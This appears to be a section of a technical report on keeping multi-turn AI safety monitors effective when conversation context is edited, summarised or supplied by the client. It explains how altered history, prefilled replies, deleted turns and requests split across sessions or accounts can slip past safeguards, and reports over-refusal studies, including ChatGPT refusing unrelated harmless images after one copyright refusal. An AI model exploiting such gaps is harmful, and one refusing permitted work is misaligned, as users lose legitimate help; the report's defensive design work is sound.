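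Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model answering more cautiously without understanding more. The steady helpfulness scores are some evidence against this, since a model that had only become more cautious should also have become less useful in the safe conversations. The added instructions may also have interfered with the multiple-choice questions rather than with the model's judgement in conversation. A provider that wants to use a model's stated assessment of the user's aim for monitoring should therefore retest that assessment after any change to the standing instructions, even if the replies have become safer.

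## What a check on context modification would need

A monitor can judge a conversation correctly only if it receives the conversation that took place. In the tests of HRGuard and TurnGate, the monitor always received it, because those conversations only grew, one turn at a time. In real products, users delete messages and re-upload pictures, and software shortens long histories to save money. Context modification is any operation that changes what the model receives, whoever carries it out. Most of it is routine, so a provider can't forbid it and has to design checks that still work after the context has changed.

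### What each kind of change can hide

| Change | Evidence a check may lose |
|---|---|
| New turn | None, unless the check covers only the latest request |
| Edited or deleted turn | The original request, although its result may still exist |
| History supplied by the client (the user's or developer's software) | Who wrote each turn, and whether any are missing |
| Reply begun on the model's behalf | Whether the model chose its own opening words |
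| Uploaded or re-uploaded image | The instructions that produced the image, and earlier decisions about it |
| Summary replacing old turns | Exact wording, and every detail the summary omits |
| Stored memory | When and how someone made a claim, and whether anyone verified it |
| Changed system prompt | The standing instructions behind the earlier replies |

People have good reasons for many of these changes. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, for example, explains how to remove secrets, personal data or injected text from a conversation.

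Stored memory can make a user's claim look like an established fact. Suppose a user mentions in March that they teach fraud-awareness courses, and the product saves a note about it. In June the same user asks for a convincing scam message. A check on the June session receives the note as background, with no sign that it rests only on the user's word. If the user has since deleted the March conversation, nobody can look up the original remark.

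A system prompt can disappear through an ordinary programming mistake. Google's *Interactions API* describes a service that retrieves the earlier conversation from Google's servers but applies the system instruction and the list of tools only to the call that contains them. A developer who sends the safety rules only with the first message therefore runs the second turn without them. The developer may not notice, because the stored conversation looks complete.

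### Who wrote each part

Every turn sent to a language model is labelled as the user's or the model's. When an application supplies the history, it also supplies the labels. Anthropic tells developers in *Create a Message* to specify the earlier turns themselves, and notes in an older guide, *Messages examples*, that turns labelled as the model's need not have come from Claude. Developers use this to show a model examples of good answers or to continue a conversation that began with another company's model. The label therefore gives a text's role in the conversation but is not evidence of who wrote it.

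In March 2025, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* warned that systems relying on conversation history supplied by the client can be manipulated. Open models are the most exposed, because whoever runs one controls everything it receives. Microsoft says products that keep the history on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, do not have this weakness. It recommends that providers store the history themselves or sign it cryptographically, with input and output filters as further protection.

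Providers can't rely on the model to notice altered history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished altered from genuine earlier output with a balanced accuracy of only 55% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

A check therefore needs a record of the source of each part of the context, which could be the user, the provider's own model, another model, the application's developer or a retrieved document. If the provider can't verify that its model wrote a passage, the check can treat the passage as the user's own text. Developers could then still import conversations, but an unverified reply saying that a request is acceptable would carry no more weight than the same assurance from the user. Anthropic already has a similar rule for files that the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust. It tells developers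 to send these files only as tool results, which keeps them separate from anyone's instructions.

Some services also let an application write the first words of the model's next reply, for example to force a particular format. This weakens a safeguard that depends on the model opening with a refusal. Anthropic has withdrawn the feature from its newest models. According to the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both return an error if an application tries to begin the reply, and developers should use the system prompt instead.

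One exception occurs when a classifier stops a reply partway through and the application asks a substitute model to continue from the partial text. Anthropic issues a token for this retry, valid for five minutes. By default, the retry fails unless it matches the refused request and any text added in the model's voice is what the first model wrote. Anthropic created the token so that customers don't pay twice, but the same technique would let a provider verify the origin of text in a model's voice before accepting it.

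### Keeping the history on the server

The three large providers can now store conversations for developers. OpenAI has a conversation object with a permanent identifier and also lets an application continue from an earlier response by giving its identifier. Google stores the history by default in its newer interface. Anthropic offers "Threads", in which the application sends only the new turn and the previous response's identifier.

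| Provider | Stored history | How long it lasts | Can the application still send its own history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Optional | 30 days by default for single responses; conversation objects are exempt from this limit | Yes |
| Google | Default in the Interactions API | 55 days for paying customers, 1 day for others | Yes |
| Anthropic | Optional, in beta | As long as the Thread exists | Yes |

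Every provider still accepts conversation histories from the client, so stored history protects only the applications that use it. OpenAI's own ChatGPT may therefore be safe from a manipulation that works on another company's product built with an OpenAI model.

An application may also have to resend a history that the provider had stored. On Google's free tier, someone who returns to a conversation after two days can continue only if the application sends its own copy. OpenAI advises applications using one of its connection modes to send the full context again if they refer to a response the server can't find. In both cases, a check should treat the history as unverified, even though the provider once held a reliable copy.

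Even a conversation stored entirely on the server can branch, because many chat products let a user go back to an earlier message and continue differently. Suppose the shared beginning contains part A, one branch adds part B and the other adds part C. Neither branch contains all three parts, but the user has received them all. To enforce rules about combined outputs, the provider therefore has to check all the branches together.

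### Signing the history

A provider that doesn't want to store conversations can sign them, as Microsoft recommends. One standard method is a message authentication code, a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can calculate. The tag for turn i could be

τᵢ = MAC(K; session, i, authorᵢ, contentᵢ, τᵢ₋₁),

where K is the provider's secret key and τᵢ₋₁ is the previous turn's tag. The application stores the turns with their tags and returns them with the next request. The provider recalculates the tags and compares them.

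If someone changes the second turn of a six-turn conversation, the provider calculates a different τ₂. Each tag is an input to the next, so the last five tags no longer match, and only the provider can produce new ones. Deleting a turn from the middle also invalidates every later tag. Including the session's identifier stops anyone from moving a signed turn into another conversation.

Turns missing from the end are harder to detect. If the application returns only the first four of six turns, all four tags are still correct, so the provider can't notice the gap unless it has stored the number of turns in the session. This is only one number per session, but a service that stores nothing between requests can't fully protect a conversation's history.

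Anthropic's check is the most extensive of this kind that the three providers describe, though it serves a different purpose. Its models produce a record of their reasoning, called a thinking block, which the application receives encrypted and sends back on the next turn. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a signature verifies that Claude generated the block. With Anthropic's newer "prefix check", the block also works only with the system prompt, tools and messages that preceded it. If any of these has changed, the application gets an error or the model answers without that reasoning.

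Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the developer guide, describes the check as protection against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

Developers can still edit a conversation under this check. If they choose to have the affected thinking blocks removed, the edited request goes through and the response lists what the service dropped. This is reasonable for Anthropic's purpose, since the reasoning it wants to protect is no longer in the conversation. A content safeguard would have to do more when it detects an edit, such as marking the history as unverified and consulting its own records.

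A check on context modification should not treat a failure as proof of misuse. Anthropic lists summaries, inserted reminders and tool changes among the ordinary practices that fail the check, and expects that some developers will have to adapt their software.

Google's signatures cover less. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, the service strictly validates them only for function calls (a model's instructions to use a tool) in the current turn. It doesn't validate earlier turns, and it accepts text or images sent back without a signature. Google also documents an exemption for function calls that its service did not generate, such as when a developer moves a conversation from another model. In multi-turn image editing, Gemini 3 Pro Image doesn't return an error if a signature is missing, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*. Google recommends returning the signatures anyway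 because the model works better with its earlier reasoning, but a safety check can't use them to establish where a picture in the conversation came from.

### Judging the result of a change

Even an authentic history can give the wrong answer if a check uses it in place of the picture. Suppose a rule forbids a picture that contains A, B and C together, although any two of them are acceptable. A user adds A and then B, deletes the turn that added A, and finally asks for C:

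| Event | Parts named in the text history | Parts in the picture | Check of the text history | Check of the resulting picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user adds A | A | A | Pass | Pass |
| The user adds B | A, B | A, B | Pass | Pass |
| The user deletes the turn that added A | B | A, B | Pass | Pass |
| The user adds C | B, C | A, B, C | Pass | Fail |

Deleting the turn removed A from the conversation but left it in the picture, so the prohibited combination shows up in the check of the picture but not in the check of the text history.

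Checking the history can also block a harmless request. Suppose someone adds A and B, has A removed from the picture, and then asks for C. The text history still mentions all three, so a simple check of it would block the request, even though the new picture would contain only B and C.

The provider can follow the contents of the picture with

Pₜ = (Pₜ₋₁ − removedₜ) ∪ addedₜ,

where Pₜ is the set of parts in the picture after step t. This bookkeeping helps because image recognition makes mistakes. If a detector recognises each part 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it recognises all three in only 0.9³, or about 73%, of cases. A provider that knows it drew A at the first step can assume A is still there until a check of the picture confirms its removal.

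Rules about a series of pictures need a second set, containing the parts of everything the user has received:

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ ∪ Pₜ.

Deleting a picture from the chat removes it from the current context but doesn't delete the copy the user has saved. Suppose a user requests three pictures that tell a prohibited story only when combined, and deletes each one before requesting the next. A check of the current context would pass every picture because the context never contains more than one, even though the user has all three by the end.

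A provider also can't check D against every rule. The user who painted out A before adding C has received one picture with A and B and another with B and C. D contains all three parts, but no single picture does, so checking D against a rule about single pictures would flag a violation that didn't happen. For each rule, the provider has to decide whether the harm comes from a single output or from a collection of them.

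OpenAI already checks every finished ChatGPT picture before the user receives it, which corresponds to a check of P. For collections, the best evidence comes from the picture-story tests by Leng and colleagues. Their best monitor read the accumulated prompts and caught 97.3% of hateful stories, while the best check without the prompts caught about 80%. The more accurate method therefore loses the most when an application deletes a prompt. The tests used fixed lists of prompts, so they do not show how much recall would fall after a deletion.

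### Tracing one image to another

To maintain P and D, a provider has to know which picture came from which. Within its own service, it can easily track this by giving each picture an identifier and saving the identifiers of its source pictures, the instruction and the results of any checks. But when a user downloads a picture and uploads it again as a new file, the picture is no longer linked to that record.

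A provider can try to restore the link by comparing digital fingerprints. An exact fingerprint matches only an identical file, so saving the picture in another format breaks the match. A perceptual fingerprint describes what the picture looks like, so it can still match after small changes, but it can also match two different pictures that look alike. Neither method helps if another company generated the picture and the provider has no copy.

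C2PA, a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, can carry the information between companies. Software attaches a signed record to the image file. The record can state what tool made the picture, how it was edited and which earlier images went into it. The signature reveals changes to the record but can't stop anyone from removing it. Screenshots don't contain the record, and many websites discard it when they process an upload.

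SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, is embedded in the picture itself. Google designed it to survive common changes such as cropping and compression, though heavy editing can make it undetectable. It is more durable than a C2PA record but holds much less information. Detecting it indicates that Google's AI generated or edited the picture, but doesn't reveal the instructions or the source images. ChatGPT's pictures carry both metadata and a watermark.

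The absence of these marks proves very little, because open models can produce pictures without them and people can remove metadata by accident. A picture that has them may still be unsafe to edit, since a valid C2PA record doesn't prove that the person shown consented.

A cautious provider would therefore use provenance only to add evidence. If it can trace an uploaded picture to an earlier session, it can recover what it knew about the parts and the original photograph. If it can't, it has to examine the picture as a new upload and apply the rules for real people if the person might be real.

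### Keeping evidence when turns disappear

A summary is meant to keep what helps the model continue its task, so it may omit details that a safety check needs. Suppose each summary keeps a given detail 90% of the time, and a harmful combination involves three details. If the software summarises the conversation five times and omissions are independent, the chance that all three details survive is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%.

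Application builders may also be unable to read the modified context. OpenAI can automatically compress a conversation when it reaches a set length, but it returns the condensed material in encrypted form. One version of the feature keeps all the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's replies and tool results with a single encrypted item, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

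An application that monitors only requests could continue much as before, but one that relies on the replies, as TurnGate does, would have to keep its own copy of them.

Anthropic gives developers more control over summaries by letting them replace its standard summarisation instructions with their own, according to its reference page. A developer could ask the model to keep safety-relevant facts, or to keep only the latest design decisions. A provider that relies on the summary for monitoring therefore depends on the developer's instructions.

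A separate risk record avoids this problem. Before the software edits or summarises a turn, it saves the few facts a later check would need, such as which parts the user received, who supplied a claim, and whether any check led to a refusal. It stores these facts outside the editable conversation. La Malfa and colleagues showed that the record can be small for some rules.

Refusals show why the record has to be separate. When a classifier stops a reply, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructs developers to remove or rephrase the request that caused it, or to clear the whole history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. The sample code clears the whole history. This is sensible for a harmless user, and much less frustrating than THRD's refusal of everything that follows. But it also removes the turn that gave a conversation-level monitor the strongest evidence of risk, and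 the instructions mention no risk score that carries over to the cleared conversation.

The application can also send a refused request to a different model. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic permits Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 as substitutes, and neither receives Fable's reasoning. A second model may correctly answer a request that the first refused by mistake. But if the request is one step in a harmful sequence, the second model may lack the reasoning that led to the refusal. Sending the risk record with the retry would solve this without forcing the second model to refuse too.

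### When to clear suspicion

A record whose entries never expire would lead a provider to penalise anyone who uses its service for long enough. The provider needs different rules for facts and suspicions. It should keep a fact, such as "the picture contains A", on the record until a check of the picture finds that A has gone. A suspicion, such as "this user may be planning a fraud", should carry less weight over time if no further evidence appears.

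HRGuard's decaying total is a tested version of this idea. The total decays by 15% a turn, so a single score of 4 falls below 1 after nine harmless turns, though the experiments by Tan and colleagues give little evidence on whether that rate is a good choice. Once the gate has fired, the decay no longer helps, even if the user explains a misunderstanding.

A more complete rule could work as follows:

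- Deleting or rewording a turn changes neither the facts nor the suspicion.
- A checked change to the picture updates P, but D still includes everything the user has received.
- Suspicion declines over harmless turns, and more slowly if it began with a refusal than with an ambiguous remark.
- A human reviewer who finds that a flag was wrong removes it, along with any restriction that depended on it.

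The user's own explanation is harder to handle because a victim and a manipulator may give the same one. The monitor can consider it when estimating the user's purpose, but it should not delete earlier evidence because of an explanation it can't verify. Privacy also affects how long a provider may keep such a record.

### The procedure

The requirements fit together in this order:

```
ON any change to the context:
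    history ← server's copy; otherwise client's copy, signatures checked
    label each part with its author; treat unverified parts as the user's
    match uploaded images with earlier images
    save the relevant facts in the risk record
    IF the change asks for no output: STOP

    draft ← model's output for the changed context
    P ← parts in the draft
    D ← parts in everything delivered so far, plus P

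    IF P breaks a rule about single outputs
       OR D breaks a rule about combined outputs
       OR suspicion exceeds the threshold:
           withhold the draft
           log the decision and offer an appeal
    ELSE:
           deliver the draft
           save D and the draft's source images
           log the decision
    apply the clearing rule
```

In the example with A, B and C, deleting the first turn triggers the procedure but requires no output, so the software only updates the record. The request for C produces a draft containing all three parts. The check finds them in P and withholds the picture. A service could also check the request first, which would avoid generating a picture that it won't deliver.

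The check has to finish before delivery, because a later refusal cannot remove a picture the user has already saved. This is harder with text, since chatbots usually display a reply as they write it. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply partway through, but the user has already seen the beginning. A long set of instructions may be useless without its ending, but the first two sentences of a short manipulative message may be all the user wanted. An application can hold back the whole reply until the check finishes, as TurnGate requires, but the user then has to wait longer.

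An appeal is useful only if the reviewer can reconstruct the decision. In the A-B-C case, a reviewer who had only the edited text would find requests for B and C and no reason for the block. The log should include the draft, the parts the check found, the rule it applied, the version of the check and any history that the provider couldn't verify.

Anthropic already returns a policy category and a short explanation when a classifier refuses a request. But its service reports the request as successful, so a developer who monitors only error messages won't notice these refusals and can't tell how many harmless users they affect.

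### What providers and application builders each have to do

The model provider has the signing key, the model's original output and usually the strongest classifiers. The application builder decides what users can edit and often combines services from several companies. If a product generates text with one company's model and images with another's, neither provider receives the complete result.

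In the table below, "tested" means researchers have measured a version of the method, and "proposed" means only arguments support it.

| Requirement | Model provider | Application builder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know who wrote each part | Verify its model's output and mark the rest as unverified | Label imported text and retrieved files correctly | Deployed for reasoning and some tool calls; proposed for ordinary replies |
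| Protect the history | Store it or sign it | Use the stored version and add to it without rewriting it | Storage deployed as an option; signing of whole conversations for content safety proposed |
| Judge the resulting state | Check each output and any collection covered by a rule | Check what the product assembles from several services | Deployed for single pictures; tested for picture stories |
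| Keep a risk record | Save refusals and delivered parts outside the conversation | Report edits and save relevant facts before summarising | Tested for conversations that only grow; proposed for edited ones |
| Track images | Record source images and attach provenance marks | Preserve the marks and send the original file | Marks deployed; their use against multi-step requests proposed |
| Decide before delivery | Withhold the draft until the check ends | Avoid displaying unchecked output | Deployed for pictures; tested for complete text replies |
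| Clear suspicion | Set the rule and let reviewers correct mistakes | Pass on corrections from users | Gradual decline tested; the full rule proposed |
| Log decisions for appeal | Return a reason and keep the evidence | Show the reason and provide a way to object | Reasons deployed in some services; appeals with the full state proposed |

The provider also depends on the builder to connect requests from the same person. Anthropic lets an application attach an identifier for each user, which Anthropic may use to help detect abuse. The identifier should be a random-looking code without a name, email address or telephone number. If the builder leaves it out, requests from thousands of people can reach Anthropic as traffic from one customer, and Anthropic can't easily tell which requests form a sequence.

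The builder's duties also depend on the interface. If the provider stores the conversation, the application can leave much of the history check to the provider, but it still has to resend the safety instructions if the service doesn't carry them over. An application that sends each image edit as a separate request has to keep its own record of the sequence.

The person who runs an open model takes on both roles. Microsoft notes that signatures would be difficult to enforce for open models without changing how the model accepts input, since that person can alter anything the model receives. A company that builds a public service on an open model can still stop its users from altering the history by keeping it on its own server, but someone who runs the model privately can leave out every check in the table.

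## The costs and limits of checking more than one request

A provider that follows this procedure will sometimes withhold a picture or a reply from someone with no harmful aim. How often that happens depends on the monitor, but even more on how rare misuse is.

### Most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Leng and colleagues measured a recall of 97.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.82% for a monitor that read all the prompts of a picture story. Suppose a monitor with the same rates checks a million sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful. It would catch 973 of the harmful sessions but also flag about 18,200 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

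That share is the monitor's precision:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of sessions that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. When misuse is this rare, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 5.1% to 5.2%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 9.7%.

With only 110 harmless sequences in the test, the plausible range for the false-positive rate was 0.2% to 6.4%, which makes a large difference here:

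| False-positive rate | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 33% |
| 1.82% | 18,200 | 5% |
| 6.4% | 63,900 | 1.5% |

TurnGate missed 17.7% of harmful conversations and stopped 16.6% of harmless ones. At those rates, if about one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about one in 200 of the conversations it stopped would be harmful.

For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. By a common rule of thumb, if n harmless sessions produce no false alarms, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so showing that a monitor is that accurate would take about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

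Ordinary conversations should produce fewer false alarms than stories written to resemble hateful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of Anthropic's filters on 5,000 random conversations from its Claude.ai service. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which would still mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations.

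Longer sessions give a monitor more chances to make a mistake. Leng and colleagues' monitor decides before every picture whether to stop, but their stories had only two to five prompts. If the harmless stories averaged three prompts and false alarms were independent from turn to turn, the monitor would wrongly stop about 11% of harmless sessions with 20 prompts. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but a false-alarm rate measured on short sessions is still a poor guide to the rate on long ones.

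Models may also refuse more as a conversation goes on. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each. The models gave fewer full answers and more refusals in later turns, apparently because they lost track of the context. They received at most the four latest replies, so a fuller history might have helped.

A threshold that works on one collection of conversations can fail completely on another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that adds up risk over a conversation. With a threshold set on one safety test, it flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in a sample. The researchers then tested two newer versions on about 1,000 ordinary sessions, using thresholds set to catch 90% of the harmful cases in a different benchmark. One version flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the sessions, depending on the calibration data,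 and the other flagged none. The researchers had removed sessions containing unsafe keywords, so even the version that flagged nothing was tested only on fairly easy material.

### Adding a second review

A provider can refuse far fewer harmless users if a slower and better check reviews the flagged sessions. Suppose this reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones:

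| Response to a flag | Harmful sessions refused | Harmless sessions refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | 973 | 18,182 | 5% |
| Refuse only if the reviewer agrees | 876 | 909 | 49% |

Because the reviewer reads only 1.9% of all sessions, the provider can use one that costs more per session. The provider misses 97 more cases but avoids more than 17,000 wrongful refusals.

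These figures depend on the reviewer making different mistakes from the monitor. If both misread the same kinds of harmless session, and the reviewer wrongly confirms half of the monitor's false alarms, only about 9% of refusals will be correct. A provider therefore has to measure the reviewer's errors on sessions the monitor has flagged, where errors will probably be more common than in ordinary traffic. Human reviewers may help, but at two minutes a case, reviewing the sessions flagged out of a million would take about 640 hours.

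Anthropic uses a version of this arrangement. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe (a small calculation on the model's internal activity) screens every exchange, and a larger combination of classifiers forms the next stage. Of the four systems they compared, this one was the most robust and needed the least computation, with a refusal rate they considered acceptable.

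### Giving a cautious answer instead of refusing

A milder response makes each false alarm less disruptive, though it doesn't reduce the number of them. In the example above, the provider could answer cautiously in the sessions that the monitor flagged but the reviewer cleared. About 17,300 harmless users and 97 harmful ones would then get a limited answer instead of a refusal.

Safe completion already provides this kind of response for text. OpenAI's summary of the work by Yuan and colleagues gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a celebration, researching a school project or building explosives. A general answer with safety advice works reasonably well for the first two purposes and gives someone building explosives less help than a full calculation would.

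A service can limit a text reply more easily than a picture. It could ask what a set of pictures is for before it draws the next one, but it can't verify the answer. Even a cautious text reply can be one of the pieces a harmful user needs.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to choose between a full answer, a cautious one and a refusal. (Li and colleagues' training method has the same name but is unrelated.) Before each reply, the model goes through four steps:

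1. It lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, from a set of 11 that includes emotional pressure and gradual escalation.
2. It makes the best case for a harmless reading and the best case for a harmful one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation an overall risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers fully at a score of 1 or 2, cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

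The researchers require both readings so that the model does not settle on one too early. Their training data included 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive subjects that a model should discuss. Reinforcement learning penalized the model as much for refusing a request that deserved a full answer as for giving a harmful reply to it.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over seven kinds of multi-turn attack and two collections of harmless prompts that sound risky:

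| Defence | Unsafe output rate | Full answers to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Red-Queen-Guard, trained on multi-turn attacks | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR, which also reasons before answering | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, fine-tuning only | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE, with reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR made the model safer, but the model then fully answered only about half of the harmless prompts. TRACE more than halved STAIR's unsafe output rate without any loss of helpfulness on these tests. On another model, Qwen3-8B, TRACE reduced the unsafe output rate from 77.0% to 13.8%. The methods of Ma and colleagues and of Li and colleagues both raised over-refusal considerably, but TRACE is good evidence that a model can become safer without refusing more.

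However, the harmless prompts were single requests, so they don't test how TRACE would treat someone who has discussed a sensitive subject for ten turns. A system that adds up signs of harm across turns is most likely to misjudge that kind of user. The attacks were also limited to English text, and about one in seven still succeeded.

### One refusal that blocked the rest of the session

A false alarm does more harm if it affects everything that follows. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) tested this in ChatGPT's web interface on 14 November 2025, when the product identified itself as GPT-5.1. In 30 sessions, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked property photograph and asked ChatGPT to remove the overlaid text. ChatGPT refused, which was correct under its copyright rules. It also refused to draw a clean version of the room, although it sometimes offered to do this itself.

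DeVilling then asked for four unrelated pictures: a modern kitchen, a cosy bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 requests. In ten control sessions without the photograph, it refused none of the 40. In all 30 test sessions, it did not draw the coffee cup but did write a short computer program when asked.

The refusals did not become less frequent during the sessions, which each lasted a few minutes. Starting a new chat fixed the problem. In 13 of the 30 sessions, ChatGPT's replies attributed the refusals to the earlier requests.

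This was a small study by one researcher, on one day, with one product and one kind of violation. The 120 requests came from only 30 sessions, so they are not independent. Even so, every test session had at least three refusals and no control session had any, which chance can't explain. A more important problem is that the control sessions had no photograph, so it's unclear whether the refusal caused the later blocks or whether a watermarked picture in the context was enough. A better control would have included the photograph with a permitted question about it. OpenAI has replaced its image model several times since, so the current product may behave differently.

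In *DALL·E becomes overly sensitive after one blocked image*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that after one image was blocked, the chat began rejecting harmless prompts for fantasy and nature scenes, but the same prompts worked in a new chat.

DeVilling suggests two explanations. ChatGPT may set a flag after a violation and keep it for the whole session, or the image filter may receive the entire conversation and misclassify a new request as a continuation of the old one. In the first case, the problem would be a poor rule for clearing the flag. The second would be a more basic problem for conversation-level checks, because it would mean that a filter can have all the context and still fail to identify which parts are relevant to the current request.

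Lasting refusals also make the false alarms in the earlier example more harmful. If each of the 18,200 wrongly flagged users had five more requests to make, the provider would refuse another 91,000 harmless requests. It would gain little protection, since DeVilling triggered the same violation in 30 sessions with no sign that the account received extra scrutiny.

### Who gets refused by mistake

An average false-positive rate can hide very different rates for different people. Suppose 2% of harmless sessions deal with sensitive material for good reasons, and a monitor flags 40% of those sessions but only 1.04% of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is 1.82%, but 44% of the false alarms come from that 2% of sessions.

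Artists and designers are likely to be affected because they often work with other people's pictures. DeVilling points out that someone might discuss a competitor's advertising images and then draft an original design in the same session. If the discussion triggers a copyright refusal, the designer loses the image generator mid-project and may not know that a new chat would restore it.

Educators may need the prohibited material itself. A monitor that reads the whole sequence of requests is more likely than a per-request check to stop a teacher from recreating propaganda for discussion, because it is better at recognising what the requests produce together.

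A refusal can harm people who are seeking help. HRGuard wrongly blocked between 5% and 8% of possible victims when its rule applied to everyone. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that repeating a refusal word for word leads users to escalate or give up. It recommends that a refusal acknowledge the person's situation and offer a next step.

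Refusals can also fall unevenly on demographic groups, according to earlier research cited in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025). A provider can detect this only by measuring false positives separately for each group and subject. The 3/n rule applies to each measurement, so a sample large enough for the whole service may be far too small for the groups most at risk of wrongful refusals.

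### Linking one user's sessions

A monitor can evaluate requests together only if it can link them. A monitor whose memory ends with the session can't connect a conversation on Monday with one on Thursday, but one that keeps a record for each account can.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such monitors, which they call stateful defences. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and filtered them to 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. Safety-trained models refused these questions, weak models usually got them wrong, and strong models without safety training agreed on the answers. The comparison of GPT-5's answers to direct and derived biosecurity questions comes from the same study.

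The benchmark shows why a monitor needs a record of earlier requests. Judging one prompt at a time, Llama Guard 3 could barely distinguish prompts derived from the refused questions from those derived from questions that models normally answer, with an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance). Training on examples of both kinds raised the AUC to 0.76.

The researchers then gave each user a buffer, a short list of that person's most suspicious requests:

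1. A classifier scores every new request for harmfulness.
2. The buffer keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from the user's history, which had up to 400 in the tests.
3. A language model reads the buffer, from most to least suspicious, and judges the user rather than the latest request.
4. If it judges the user harmful, the service refuses everything that user sends from then on.

A buffer that keeps a user's most suspicious requests works better than one that keeps the most recent, because later requests don't automatically push out older evidence. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller Llama Guard, it raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge has to be capable enough to interpret the collected requests.

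An AUC of 0.86 is still too low for automatic bans. If the scores of harmful and harmless users formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users would catch only about 21% of harmful ones. If one user in a thousand were harmful, only about 2% of flagged users would be, and each mistake would close a harmless user's account rather than end one session. Attackers who adapted to the buffer could also raise its false-positive rate significantly. The buffer is better suited to choosing which accounts a person should review.

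### Linking requests across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines evidence from different accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with requests of similar meaning, whoever sent them. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

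The researchers hid cybersecurity attacks in a stream of ordinary work by AI agents and compared this monitor with one that judges each conversation separately:

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
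| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking clearly helped, but with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a stream with 272 harmful conversations would still include about 400 wrongful refusals. The researchers expect the advantage to shrink as harmless traffic becomes very large, and a public service probably has a much higher ratio of harmless to harmful conversations.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor. They found, among other problems, that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused many false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to remove duplicates and show the language model only the most suspicious examples.

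### TwinGate: linking requests without knowing the user

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a provider that receives a mixed stream of anonymous requests and has to connect them by meaning alone. The system converts each request into two vectors, or lists of numbers that represent a text. The semantic vector s represents the request's literal meaning. The intent vector z comes from a model trained to give similar vectors to different pieces of the same harmful project, even if their subjects seem unrelated.

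For a new request t, TwinGate compares both vectors with those of every earlier request j in its memory:

- If the largest value of sₜ · sⱼ exceeds a threshold, someone has already asked practically the same thing, and TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
- Otherwise, if the largest value of zₜ · zⱼ exceeds another threshold, TwinGate blocks the request as part of a known harmful cluster.
- If neither applies, the request passes.

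Repeating earlier decisions protects users who ask common harmless questions, which the intent model might otherwise group together.

Sun, Li and colleagues tested the system on harmful projects that were not in its training data. It blocked at least one piece in more than 76% of these projects, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. On average, the first block came between the second and third piece. Requiring two matching earlier requests instead of one lowered recall from 77% to 73% and delayed the first block by almost one request.

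The false-positive rate is per request, so someone who sends many requests faces a higher risk of being wrongly blocked at least once. If errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block.

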